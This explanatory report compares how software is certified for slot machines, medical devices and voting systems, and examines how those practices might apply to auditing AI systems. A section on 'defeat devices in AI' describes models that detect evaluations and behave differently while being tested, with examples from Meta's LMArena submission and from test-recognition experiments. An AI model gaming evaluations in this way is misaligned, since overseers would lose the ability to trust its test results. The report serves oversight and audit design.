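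A change plan lets the FDA approve software versions that do not exist yet, along with the tests they must pass, whereas Nevada approves a single fixed program. The manufacturer runs those tests. The FDA can set performance requirements and make the company report a device that does not work as the plan intended, but it may not hear about a badly run test until something goes wrong.

The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, points out that the list is incomplete because the FDA finds the devices by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. None of the authorised devices used generative AI or a large language model, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. The FDA is still working out how to regulate devices that do, and in August 2026 asked for comments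 on a discussion paper (FDA, 2026). Its experience with AI so far therefore comes from tools with narrower tasks, for which it is easier to say in advance what a good update looks like.

Most of these devices reached the market through an undemanding route called 510(k) clearance, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 96% of the 1,247 devices listed in July 2025 had been cleared this way. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials and publications on every AI device cleared by early December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and researchers had tested three for their effect on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions. Reading a device's source code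 would not show whether it helps patients, because a program can do exactly what its designers intended and still not help them.

### Is it enough to review the process?

A small staff can cover far more products by reading documents than by reading code. At 200 lines an hour, reading 100,000 lines once would take one person 500 hours, or about three months of full-time work. The FDA authorised 253 AI devices in 2024. If each had that much code, reading it all would take more than 60 people a year, and AI devices are only a fraction of what the FDA reviews. The reviewers would also need to understand both the programming and the medicine, and much of their work would be out of date after the next update. Automated analysis is much faster, but someone still has to separate real faults from false alarms.

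Documents also contain information that a code reviewer needs. The code might show that a pump never delivers more than 50 millilitres an hour, but not whether 50 is a safe limit for the patients who will use it. The reviewer has to find the safe limit in the requirements and the risk file. In the St. Jude case, the test plan and the battery records revealed problems that a reviewer could not have found in the code.

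But the manufacturer writes the documents, and a company that misjudges a risk will probably misjudge it in them too. St. Jude's risk files looked reassuring because the company had left out the most worrying part of its own consultants' findings. A regulator could have corrected the files by demanding the 2014 assessment or reading the code. The FDA obtained the assessment only after MedSec had published its own findings.

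The 87 infusion pump recalls are weaker evidence for code review than they appear. Defective software clearly reached hospitals despite the FDA's oversight, but some of the failures were mechanical or electrical, and the FDA has since asked for more documentation. There was also no comparison group of pumps whose code the FDA had analysed before sale, so nobody knows how many of the recalls such analysis could have prevented.

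A sensible compromise would be to rely on documents for most products and analyse the code of those that seem most dangerous. The FDA did something like this with pumps, after receiving tens of thousands of reports about them. Security weaknesses are harder to target this way. Nobody is known to have been harmed through the flaws in the pacemakers, so the FDA had no reports of injuries to prompt it to analyse their code.

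## How is voting software examined, and what has code review found?

Voting systems are harder to check than slot machines or drug pumps because the ballot is secret. Voters can't look up how a machine counted their votes the way bank customers can compare their statements with their receipts, so a few wrong lines of code could change a result without anyone complaining. In the United States, independent laboratories read the manufacturer's source code before a voting system gets federal certification, which goes further than the FDA's review of documents. Even so, outside experts have found serious flaws in systems that had already passed.

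### Federal certification step by step

The Help America Vote Act of 2002 created the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a federal agency that certifies voting systems against the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG). Federal law does not require states to use certified systems. According to the EAC's *The Road to Widespread Deployment of Next Generation VVSG 2.0-Certified Voting Systems* (2026), some states require certification, others require only testing by a federally accredited laboratory, and some ignore the programme.

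The manufacturer applies to the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) and hires an accredited laboratory. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, assesses each laboratory's competence before the EAC accredits it. Each of the eight systems listed in the EAC's *Voting Systems Under Test* (2026) was being tested by one of two laboratories, Pro V&V or SLI Compliance. SLI is a division of GLI, the company that tests slot machines.

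Manufacturers typically pay the laboratory about $1 million to test a new system. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual Version 3.1* (2026) states that these fees are not a conflict of interest, but it bars laboratories and their testers from having other financial ties to the manufacturer or testing a system they helped develop. The rules allowed waivers until the commission removed that option in March 2026.

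The laboratory then attacks the system. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Voting System Testing and Certification Program Manual Version 3.0* sets the rules for these attacks, which are meant to catch flaws that ordinary testing against the guidelines may miss. The testers draw up a list of likely threats for the EAC to approve. They then try to break into machines set up as they would be in an election, and the manufacturer must attest that it has dealt with every critical weakness they find. Congress has since required penetration testing by law, according to a presentation by the U.S. Election Assistance Commission (2026).

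Before the main review, the laboratory reads at least 1% of the code in each software package to judge whether it is ready. For a program of 300,000 lines, that is 3,000 lines, or about two days' reading for one person. If the code seems mature enough, the laboratory writes a test plan, gets the EAC's approval, and begins the full source code review and the tests. SLI may check a system against about 1,200 requirements. Many of them apply to several components, so a new system can need 6,000 to 8,000 tests. Testing Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard system reportedly took more than 6,000 hours of laboratory staff time.

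Much of this work is about compliance. For example, for each programming language it uses, the manufacturer names a coding convention, which is a set of rules for laying out and writing code. The EAC treats breaches as minor deficiencies, but the manufacturer still has to correct them. Tidy code is easier to review, but checking whether code follows the rules is a different task from looking for ways someone could use it to steal an election.

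### The trusted build and escrow

In a trusted build, the laboratory compiles the reviewed code itself, and the manufacturer may only watch.

The laboratory first records a hash of every piece of source code it has reviewed. It then wipes a computer, installs the compilers and other tools, and records a hash of that set-up. Next it checks that the source code still matches the earlier hashes, compiles it, and records hashes of the resulting programs and installation disks. Finally, it installs the programs on the machines under test and records a hash of each voting system file there.

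The procedure's one weak point is that it relies on the compiler being sound. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that adds a back door to a program whose source code contains none. A laboratory using such a compiler would follow every step correctly and still produce a program with a back door.

The laboratory deposits the source code, compiled programs, hashes, build instructions and a copy of the build computer's storage with the EAC. This is a form of escrow, in which a third party holds material for later use. Counties often keep voting systems for over a decade, and the EAC can use this material to establish what it certified even if the manufacturer has gone out of business.

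The manufacturer must also give election officials a way to check that their machines still match the certified version, usually a disk or similar device that starts the computer and computes the hashes itself. This gives an altered voting program less chance to report a false hash than it would have if the machine checked itself, as happens in many casino inspections. The EAC helps states with these checks. Any modification that the EAC has not authorised voids the certificate.

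### Which systems meet the new guidelines?

The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC) adopted version 2.0 of the guidelines in February 2021 but did not certify a system to it until July 2025. The EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026) records the first two certifications. The EAC certified an update of the first system in June 2026, and VotingWorks (2026), a nonprofit manufacturer, announced that September that its own system had been certified.

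| System certified to VVSG 2.0 | Manufacturer | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Verity Vanguard 1.0 | Hart InterCivic | 7 July 2025 |
| VSR1 2.1 | Smartmatic | 26 November 2025 |
| Verity Vanguard 1.1 | Hart InterCivic | 26 June 2026 |
| VxSuite 4.0 | VotingWorks | Announced 28 September 2026 |

Another seven systems were in testing or application for version 2.0 in November 2026, including systems from Election Systems & Software (ES&S) and from Liberty Vote, which bought Dominion Voting Systems. Every other certified system met an older standard, usually the 2005 guidelines. The EAC expects counties to replace more than half of U.S. voting equipment between 2026 and 2032, though not always with systems certified to version 2.0. Replacing all the equipment in 2028 would cost about $2.71 billion.

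Anyone can read the code of VxSuite, the first open-source voting system to get federal certification. According to *VotingWorks VxSuite 4.0 Voting System Test Report* (Bickley, 2026), SLI reviewed and tested the system from December 2024 to June 2026. The report went through three versions as the EAC sent comments. It comes with the hashes and a record of the trusted build, but SLI marked the results of its source code review as proprietary, so the public can't read what the reviewers found.

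The test report also indicates how much code the review left out. VxSuite runs on a version of the Linux operating system and uses dozens of ready-made components, including the Chromium web browser. SLI had to confirm that these components were unmodified or review any modifications. It did not have to review the browser itself, which has far more code than a voting program. A flaw in one of these components could affect the voting system even if VotingWorks' own code had no flaws.

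Kooyman (2026) argues in *Election integrity requires free software* that voting software should be public so that anyone can test it and suggest improvements before problems affect an election. VotingWorks accepts suggestions, but only its own staff can change its code. Ben Adida, who runs VotingWorks, told Votebeat (2025) that any changes also have to go back to the EAC before customers can install them. A county might therefore still be using a faulty version months after a volunteer reports the bug.

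### California and Ohio take a second look

In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned the Top-to-Bottom Review, a new examination of voting systems the state had already approved. The University of California ran the review under the computer scientists Matt Bishop and David Wagner. It covered systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. For each system, one team read the source code while another, a red team, attacked real machines. Others reviewed the documents and tested whether voters with disabilities could use the equipment. The source code teams started at the end of May and delivered their reports on 20 July.

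The reviewers found serious security flaws in all three systems. In Diebold's, an attacker who tampered with one voting machine could spread a virus across a county. The virus would travel on a memory card to the central computer that collected the results, then spread to the cards that officials prepared for the next election. The reviewers also concluded that many of the weaknesses came from the basic design, so fixing bugs one at a time was unlikely to make the system secure.

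In August Bowen withdrew approval of all three systems and reapproved them with conditions. Polling places could generally have only one Diebold or Sequoia touchscreen machine each, mainly for voters with disabilities, and officials had to hand-count every vote cast on those machines. Bowen also withdrew approval of a fourth system, made by ES&S, because the company submitted it too late for the review. The state reapproved it after a separate examination. ES&S had a strong reason to cooperate because it could not sell its system in the state without handing over the code.

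Ohio followed later that year with a study called EVEREST. Secretary of State Jennifer Brunner gave academic teams the source code and equipment of ES&S, Hart and Premier, which was Diebold's new name for its voting business. The researchers came from Pennsylvania State University, the University of Pennsylvania and a security firm with links to the University of California, Santa Barbara. Those working on the ES&S system had about ten weeks to review hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and they found exploitable flaws in almost every component. On one touchscreen machine, an attacker could use a magnet and a handheld computer to imitate the device poll workers used to control it.

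Brunner recommended replacing touchscreen machines with paper ballots and scanners. Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, switched to paper before the March 2008 primary, but the state did not adopt the whole plan.

Manufacturers and some election officials called the tests unrealistic. The researchers had source code, manuals and plenty of time alone with the machines, whereas an attacker at a polling place would have only a few minutes, with poll workers nearby. Bishop acknowledged that the California red teams had not assessed whether local security procedures would stop their attacks. The reviews are therefore little help in judging how likely an attack was. But elections also have to be protected from some people who work in election offices and have keys.

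The reviews are better evidence about certification. Within weeks, the teams found flaws that official testing had missed or let through, probably because they were looking for ways to attack the system. They also didn't depend on manufacturers for business. But they did not find everything. After the March 2008 primary, staff in Butler County, Ohio, noticed that the central computer had failed to record votes from a memory card. Premier first blamed antivirus software, then admitted that its product had contained a programming error for about ten years. The error was accidental, and it was discovered because someone compared two totals.

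### Swiss Post publishes its code

Swiss Post, Switzerland's national postal service, offered cantons an internet voting system built by the Spanish company Scytl. Before allowing wider use of a new version, the federal government required Swiss Post to publish the source code and invite hackers to attack the system. About 3,200 people signed up for the four-week test in February and March 2019, and none managed to manipulate a vote.

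In March 2019, three cryptographers who had read the code, Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague, announced a flaw that would let an insider change votes and then produce a valid-looking proof that nothing had changed. The researchers Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni found the same flaw independently.

The flaw was in the shuffle, in which servers mix the encrypted votes so that nobody can connect a vote with a voter. Each server must prove that it put out the same votes it took in, without revealing how it reordered them. To do this, it first publishes commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. Nobody else can read the number inside, and the server should not be able to change it later.

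The commitment to a number *m* is C = g^m · h^r, where *r* is a random number that hides *m*, and *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers. The method is safe only if nobody knows an *x* for which h = g^x. Someone who knows *x* can rewrite the commitment as g^(m + xr) and look for other values of *m* and *r* that give the same exponent.

In a small example, exponents wrap around at 11 and *x* is 3. A server commits to m = 2 with r = 4, which gives 2 + 3 × 4 = 14, or 3 after wrapping around. To pretend later that it committed to 5, the server can choose r = 3, because 5 + 3 × 3 is also 14. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so finding *x* from the public numbers *g* and *h* is practically impossible. But Scytl's code let the server generate *g* and *h* itself, without proving that it did not know *x*.

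Swiss Post pointed out that an attacker would have needed control of its secured computers, but the proof existed so that the public would not have to trust whoever controlled those computers. The hackers were attacking from outside, so they were unlikely to find this problem however many took part.

Swiss Post said that the flaw had been discovered in 2017 but that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Earlier reviewers had therefore not all missed the flaw. The later checks failed to notice that the repair was incomplete, which is probably more common than missing a flaw altogether.

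The first flaw affected only the new version. Later that month the same three cryptographers reported a second flaw, which also affected the system four cantons were using. An attacker who controlled a voter's device could spoil the vote while the voter still saw the correct confirmation codes. Swiss Post withdrew the system before the national votes in May, and the government found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. Swiss Post later took over development from Scytl and published a new system's code, and cantons resumed trials in 2023.

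### Checking the result instead of the code

Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at MIT, and John Wack, of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposed a different approach in 2006. They called a voting system software-independent if an undetected change or error in its software cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the election outcome. The software may be faulty or even malicious, as long as there is a way to detect a wrong result. VVSG 2.0 requires voting systems to be software-independent.

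A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails the test, because there is no independent record to check the total against. Hand-marked paper ballots counted by a scanner can pass, since officials can recount the paper. Machines that print a ballot for the voter are less clear-cut, because voters may not notice printing errors. In a 2020 experiment at the University of Michigan, researchers set the machines to change one vote on each printed ballot. Only 40% of participants looked over their ballots at all, and fewer than 7% reported the error to a poll worker. If voters don't check their printed ballots, an audit can confirm only that the printed votes were counted correctly, not that they match what voters chose.

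Recounting every ballot is slow, so statisticians developed the risk-limiting audit. Officials draw paper ballots at random until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they don't find that evidence, they count all the ballots by hand. The risk limit, α, is the largest chance that the audit will accept a wrong winner. Colorado carried out the first statewide audits of this kind in 2017.

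The simplest form is the ballot-polling audit. Suppose the machines report that Alice beat Bob by 55% to 45%, a margin *m* of 0.10. The auditors start with a score of 1 and multiply it by 1 + *m* = 1.1 for each vote for Alice and by 1 − *m* = 0.9 for each vote for Bob. With a risk limit α of 5%, they stop and accept the result when the score reaches 1/α = 20.

If the true result was a tie, both multipliers are equally likely and average exactly 1. The score then behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar and has at most a one in twenty chance of ever reaching twenty dollars. If Bob really won, the chance is even lower.

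If the reported result is right, the logarithm of the score rises by an average of 0.55 × ln(1.1) + 0.45 × ln(0.9) per ballot. That is about 0.005, or m²/2. It has to reach ln(20), which is about 3, so the audit needs about 3 ÷ 0.005 = 600 ballots. In general:

expected number of ballots ≈ 2 ln(1/α) / m²

For a 2-point margin, the formula gives 2 × 3 ÷ 0.0004, or about 15,000 ballots. Halving the margin quadruples the sample. The size of the electorate makes almost no difference unless the sample includes a large share of the ballots, so a city and a state with the same margin would need roughly the same sample.

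Auditors can check far fewer ballots if the system records how it read each one. They can then compare individual ballots with their records, and the sample size grows in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/m², where m is the margin. If they find no discrepancies, a common method needs about 60 ballots for a 10-point margin and about 310 for a 2-point margin. This requires a little more access to the system's records, but nobody has to read the code.

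Very close elections still require checking a large number of ballots. Joe Biden won Georgia in 2020 by about 0.24 percentage points, a margin at which the ballot-polling formula gives a sample size of more than a million ballots. Georgia instead counted all five million by hand. The count confirmed Biden's victory and found several thousand ballots missing from the original totals, including about 2,600 in Floyd County. The causes were human mistakes, such as failing to scan ballots or upload a memory card, so reading the source code would not have helped.

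Audits work only if the set of paper ballots is complete and well guarded. They can show that a result is wrong but not why, and they do not reveal whether a machine leaks how people voted. They also come after the election, so a machine could break down at noon, leave voters waiting for hours and still pass. Code review and testing remain useful for such problems, but with an audit, the winner no longer depends on reviewers having noticed everything.

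### When voting software leaked

In January 2021 a data firm working for lawyers allied with Donald Trump copied Dominion voting software in Coffee County, Georgia. Local officials let the firm's staff in, but the state had not authorised the copying. Several other people later downloaded the files from a website.

That May, Tina Peters, the clerk of Mesa County, Colorado, let an outsider use another man's access badge to copy the hard drive of the county's election server. The outsider made one copy before state officials installed a new trusted build and another afterwards. Both copies appeared online in August. Peters was looking for evidence of fraud, but the local district attorney, a Republican, investigated the main claims and found no evidence of outside interference. A jury convicted Peters on seven charges in 2024. The trusted build had preserved the match between the source code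 and the installed program, but it had not kept the program secret.

The copies contained compiled programs and settings but no source code. Even so, anyone who had them could build a working replica of the system and practise attacks on it in private. This weakens the manufacturers' objection to the 2007 reviews, because outsiders now had the software and unlimited time to examine it.

Experts disagreed about how much harm this did. A group of computer scientists and election security specialists warned that the leaks had made attacks more likely and called for risk-limiting audits. Geoff Hale, who led election security at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said the agency had always assumed that hostile groups knew of the systems' weaknesses. He said the release did not change its advice to rely on paper records and audits. Georgia's election officials also played down the danger, although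 they replaced Coffee County's equipment.

For a court case, J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, examined a Dominion ballot-marking machine of the kind Georgia's voters use. He found ways to change votes without having the source code. CISA confirmed several of the vulnerabilities in 2022 but had no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election. The research organisation MITRE, in a study that Dominion paid for, judged the attacks impractical, assuming that officials strictly controlled access to the equipment. Halderman and other critics replied that the Coffee County officials had themselves given outsiders access.

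The two sides were partly answering different questions. A copy of the software makes it easier to find a weakness, but an attacker still has to reach the machines to use it, and a good audit of the paper ballots would probably expose a changed result. Hale's argument is strongest in states that have such audits, and weaker when the attacker wants to cause a breakdown or make the public doubt the result, because an audit can only repair that damage afterwards.

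Keeping the code secret had not made the software safe, but losing that secrecy this way was worse than publishing the code in advance. Swiss Post's critics reported the flaws they found, and Swiss Post could withdraw the system before the next vote. The people who obtained the Dominion files had no obligation to report flaws, and counties were already using the machines. Even known flaws took years to fix. The EAC certified Dominion's updated software in March 2023, but Georgia put off installing it until after the 2024 presidential election because of the time needed to update machines statewide.

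## Which certification practices carry over to AI systems?

AI regulators could copy much of what gambling, medical device and voting regulators do. They could block a product until it passes, demand documents, record hashes and order a faulty version off the market. Code review is harder to copy, because nobody can read a trained model's weights and work out what it will do.

| | Slot machines (mainly Nevada) | Medical devices (FDA) | Voting systems (EAC) |
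|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand code | The state regulator, which can refuse approval | The FDA can ask for more information, presumably including code | The EAC, as a condition of certification, and some states |
| What the manufacturer hands over | Source code, compiled program and payout mathematics, to a laboratory | Risk file, requirements, design documents and test reports | Source code, build tools and documents |
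| Who reads the code | A private laboratory | Normally only the manufacturer | A private laboratory, and academics in California and Ohio in 2007 |
| How officials check the version in use | Hashes on the casino floor | Version numbers and factory inspections | A trusted build, then hashes |
| Updates | Usually need a new certificate and approval | Significant changes need a new submission unless an authorised plan covers them | The EAC must authorise every modification |
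| Who pays | The manufacturer | Manufacturers, through fees, and taxpayers | The manufacturer pays the laboratory |
| What the checks missed | A corrupt official's changes, and predictable random numbers in Missouri | Faulty infusion pumps and insecure heart devices | Serious security flaws and a ten-year-old counting error |

Products with serious problems passed certification even where laboratories could read the code. But regulators could keep a product off the market, which gave manufacturers a strong reason to cooperate, and most AI auditors have no such power.

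### An AI assistant in the casino procedure

Suppose a bank wants to offer an AI assistant that answers customers' questions and can move money between accounts, and a regulator puts it through Nevada's procedure. Much of the assistant is conventional software, and the rest is the model's weights. The software includes the program that trained the model, the program that runs it, a filter that blocks some requests and a tool that carries out transfers. Reviewers can read and test these programs like any others, although some filters are themselves small trained models.

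A bank seeking certification for an AI assistant would have to submit more than a slot machine manufacturer does. The manufacturer can leave out decorative artwork, but almost any part of the assistant can change its answers, including the system prompt and the documents the model looks up. The bank may be renting the model from an AI company and have no weights to submit.

Contractors write part of some gambling games. The Nevada Gaming Commission can order such a contractor to apply for a finding of suitability. If the contractor fails, the state will not approve any new machine that contains its code. An AI regulator would need similar power over the company that trained the model.

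Another Nevada rule would be harder for AI developers to comply with. After examining a new machine, the regulator's laboratory writes an explanation of how the machine works. The manufacturer must correct any errors and then certify, under penalty of perjury, that the explanation is correct to the best of its knowledge. An AI developer could sign such a statement about the payment tool. It could also describe the model's training and test results, but it could not honestly claim to know how the weights produce each answer.

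The code review would work for the payment tool but not for the weights. In the tool's code, a reviewer might find a line that prompts the customer to confirm any transfer above $500, then check that no other route through the program avoids it. The weights have no such lines, only numbers such as 0.0137, and the effect of each depends on billions of others. Reading 100 billion of them at one a second would take more than 3,000 years and reveal almost nothing about the assistant.

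Hashing works as well on model weights as on a slot machine's program. The regulator would also need hashes of the system prompt, the filter and the settings, because the bank could change the assistant's behaviour through any of these. If the bank added an instruction to the system prompt to recommend its own savings accounts first, the hash of the weights would stay the same.

The field check is harder. An inspector can plug a cable into a slot machine, but the assistant runs in a data centre and customers see only its text. The inspector would need another way to check which weights produced that text.

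Nevada's rules for gambling machines after approval would be easy to adopt for AI systems. A manufacturer must tell the regulator within three business days of learning that an approved machine no longer meets the standards. State law (*NRS 463.305*) requires the regulator to keep a list of approved machines and lets it order a casino to remove one that has lost its approval. Manufacturers must also employ someone who understands each machine and can answer the regulator's questions by a deadline. An AI company could employ such an expert, though nobody would know the answers to some of the regulator's questions.

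### Why an auditor can't just rebuild the model

For an AI model, the nearest equivalent of a trusted build is to repeat the training, which would be extremely expensive.

A common rule of thumb, for models that use all their weights on every token, is:

calculations needed ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

Suppose the assistant's model has 400 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Repeating the training would take about 3.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, or 25 million hours on a chip that performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second. With 10,000 of these chips at $2 per chip per hour, the laboratory would finish in about three and a half months and spend $50 million, about 50 times the cost of testing a new voting system.

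The laboratory would also need the same training data in the same order. The data could include personal information, licensed books, ratings from people the developer hired and text generated by earlier models.

Even then, the new weights would probably not match the originals. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. For example, if a computer that keeps only three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 makes no difference. If it adds the two 4s together first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The chips that train a model work in parallel and do not always add numbers in the same order, and small differences affect every later step. Engineers can force a fixed order, but this tends to slow training and may not produce matching weights on different hardware.

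Even a tiny rounding difference gives a rebuilt model a completely different hash, so the laboratory could not use hashes to tell an honest rebuild from a tampered model. To decide whether two models were "materially identical", as Nevada requires of compiled programs, the laboratory would have to test how they behave, which it was trying to avoid.

Auditors would also learn less from a perfect rebuild of an AI model than from one of a voting machine's software. The trusted build shows that the program in use came from source code that a reviewer has read. Rebuilding a model would show that its weights came from particular training code and data, but nobody can predict a model's behaviour from those in any detail. A rebuild would still help auditors confirm that the developer had not secretly added training examples, though they could get part of that assurance with less work by observing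 the original training or repeating a short stretch of it. Nevada's legislature similarly found, in *NRS 463.670* of the Nevada Revised Statutes (2022), that gambling equipment is much easier to inspect when inspectors can see components before assembly and examine manufacturing methods.

### The missing specification

Slot machine reviewers have clear requirements to check. The Nevada Gaming Commission requires every wager to have a theoretical payout of at least 75%. Suppose a $1 bet has a one in 1,000 chance of winning $500 and a one in ten chance of winning $3. The average payout is $500/1,000 + $3/10 = $0.80, or 80%, so the game passes. The reviewer can calculate this from the code without playing the game. Infusion pumps and voting machines have similarly clear requirements, such as a maximum flow rate or a vote total that matches the ballots.

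Nobody has a formula for judging whether an AI system has given a bank customer a good answer. A regulator could forbid misleading advice, but two honest experts might disagree about whether leaving out a risk made an answer misleading. Some AI companies publish long documents about how their models should behave, but these leave a lot to judgement.

The lack of an exact specification is a bigger obstacle than the lack of readable code. If researchers learned to translate weights into plain English, auditors might discover that the assistant mentions fees only when customers ask about them, but they would still have to decide whether that was acceptable.

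Auditors could learn a lot without seeing inside the model if they had an exact rule to test. Suppose the rule allows an assistant to state the wrong fee in no more than one answer in 1,000. Auditors could check 3,000 answers chosen at random from real conversations. If the true error rate were above the limit, the chance of finding no errors would be less than 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. This test could still miss a very rare fault, including one that someone had hidden on purpose.

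Developers can make auditing easier by putting strict rules in conventional code. If an AI assistant's payment tool rejects every large transfer that the customer has not confirmed, a reviewer can verify that rule regardless of what the model does. However, the rule would not stop the assistant from persuading a customer to confirm a foolish transfer. A certificate should therefore list the properties that the auditors checked instead of declaring the whole assistant safe. Under Nevada's rules, approval of a slot machine likewise does not certify that the machine is safe.

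For a model that changes every few weeks, the FDA's change plans look more practical than Nevada's approach, but they need specifications too. The regulator and the developer would first have to agree on what a general-purpose assistant must do to pass.

### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

Even an exact specification is of little use if a product behaves differently during the test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of using software to evade emissions standards in diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2015. Regulators call this kind of feature a defeat device. The cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted pollution, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

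In an official emissions test, a car runs on rollers and follows a published speed profile. One American test covers 11.04 miles in about 31 minutes. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) blames the diesel emissions scandal on regulators' reliance on a single, precisely defined test, which made it easy for programmers to identify test conditions.

In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out how the software recognised the test. When the engine started, the software put the car in its cleaner mode if the temperatures and air pressure were within certain ranges. It then compared the car's distance and travel time with as many as seven stored profiles, several of which closely matched official tests. Once the car no longer matched any profile, the software switched to the dirtier mode. A driver who went straight onto a motorway, for example, would soon leave the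 profile of a city test. Using the cleaner mode on an ordinary trip was acceptable, but using the dirtier mode during a test could have exposed the software.

Volkswagen had a practical reason to cheat. Recirculating exhaust gas through the engine reduces nitrogen oxides but produces more soot, which wears out the filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, when the rules required 120,000.

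The cheating came to light because researchers measured the exhaust on the road. According to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, an announcement by California's air regulator (CARB), officials began investigating after researchers at West Virginia University, working with a nonprofit organisation, raised questions about the cars' emissions. Volkswagen admitted using the software when the regulators demanded an explanation.

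Code access helped establish how the cheating worked and how far it had spread. Contag and colleagues found technical documents on car-tuning websites and downloaded much of the software from Volkswagen's own portal for repair shops. They wrote a program that searched 926 versions of the engine software and found a potential defeat device in 406. They also discovered that some versions from December 2014, when California was already investigating, checked the steering wheel to detect emissions tests more precisely.

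Regulators with the code might have caught Volkswagen earlier, but only if they knew what to look for. The documents called the function that detected emissions tests an "acoustic condition", as if it concerned noise. The supplier Bosch apparently wrote the code, and carmakers set the numbers that controlled it. In some software for the Amarok pickup, the detector was present but switched off, so someone who read the code without those numbers could not have told which cars were cheating. An AI auditor who gets the code but not the weights has a similar problem.

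The search program also looked only for comparisons with driving profiles, so it could not detect the timer in the Fiat 500X, which the researchers found by hand. After 26 minutes and 40 seconds, the car's software cleaned its nitrogen oxide trap less often. An environmental group had already reported high emissions from the car, so once again measurements came before code analysis.

The road measurements that exposed Volkswagen's software defeat device were black-box tests. The researchers only had to drive in a way that the software did not classify as a test. Contag and colleagues argue that black-box testing makes such a device almost impossible to discover during a test, and that is true when the test is a predictable laboratory one.

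### Defeat devices in AI

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) uses "defeat device" for AI systems that detect an evaluation, secretly change their behaviour and get a better result than they would in normal use. One of its examples is from April 2025, when Meta submitted Llama-4 Maverick Experimental to LMArena, a site that ranks models by comparing their answers. The model briefly ranked second, but Meta released a different version of Maverick to the public.

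LMArena could have exposed this difference by comparing hashes if it had access to both sets of weights. Hashes would not help in the more worrying cases, where the same model behaves differently when it detects a test. Ferrara argues that models can learn to do this in training without anyone intending it. In that case, an auditor could read all the developer's code without finding anything like Volkswagen's stored profiles, and there might be no responsible engineer to question.

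Some models can already recognise tests fairly well. Ferrara cites a 2025 experiment in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished evaluations from ordinary use with an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A model that recognises a test may still behave as it normally would, so auditors also have to check whether its behaviour changes.

To do that, Ferrara proposes changing one possible clue at a time and comparing the model's answers. An auditor might ask the bank's assistant about overdraft fees in a neat multiple-choice question, then in a misspelt message from an angry customer. Transluce similarly varied the supposed user's employer. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* describes an equivalent for cars, in which testers depart slightly from the official driving profile and set a limit on how much the emissions may change. Auditors can run such tests on AI systems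 with black-box access, but they can only vary the clues they think of.

### Should auditors work for the government?

Nevada and the EAC leave most of the testing to private laboratories, whereas FDA staff review many medical devices. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit regimes, eight in the United States and one in the European Union, including aviation, accounting and medical software. Government bodies tended to do more of the work when the risks were serious or uncertain, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to check. They also did more in industries with only a few large companies. In aviation, officials help write the rules, collect the evidence and judge it, while private firms do most of this for radio devices.

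Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in grey-box and white-box tests of advanced AI, especially those that concern national security. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might itself produce dangerous information, and governments can require security clearances. There are also few leading developers, so officials would not have to test thousands of models. Stein and colleagues would leave most audits of company management and security, along with standard black-box tests, to private auditors under public supervision.

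The evidence for this division is limited. It shows who does the auditing in each industry, not how well the auditing works, so an industry could have a poor arrangement and still fit the pattern. Aviation is an awkward model because the US regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

Government auditing would also need a lot of staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that the FDA had about 1,200 people auditing medical devices and that the US nuclear regulator had about 40 working on cybersecurity. They scaled these numbers to a US AI industry with $25 billion in annual revenue. The FDA's ratio gave 100 to 200 people, and the nuclear regulator's gave 1,250 to 2,000. Their recommendation of hundreds of auditors is therefore very rough.

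Brundage and colleagues argue for private auditors, both commercial and nonprofit, with deep access to AI companies. They doubt that governments alone would have enough expertise or move quickly enough. They point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict agreements. To keep auditors honest, they propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and contract terms that stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A separate nonprofit body, with government-approved standards, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

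Who chooses and pays the auditor may matter more than whether the auditor is a public employee. Ronald Harris was a public employee, working for Nevada's regulator, when he rigged slot machines. Stein and colleagues cite an experiment that the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues ran with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The factories normally chose and paid the private firms that measured their pollution. The researchers instead assigned the firms at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. The firms became much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers introduced these changes together, so it is hard to know how much each one helped.

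An AI regulator could do the same by charging developers a fee and using it to hire private auditors it chooses. That would give the regulator private expertise without making auditors depend on the companies they examine. Government specialists could still run tests that require classified knowledge.

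## What do activations and weights reveal that queries do not?

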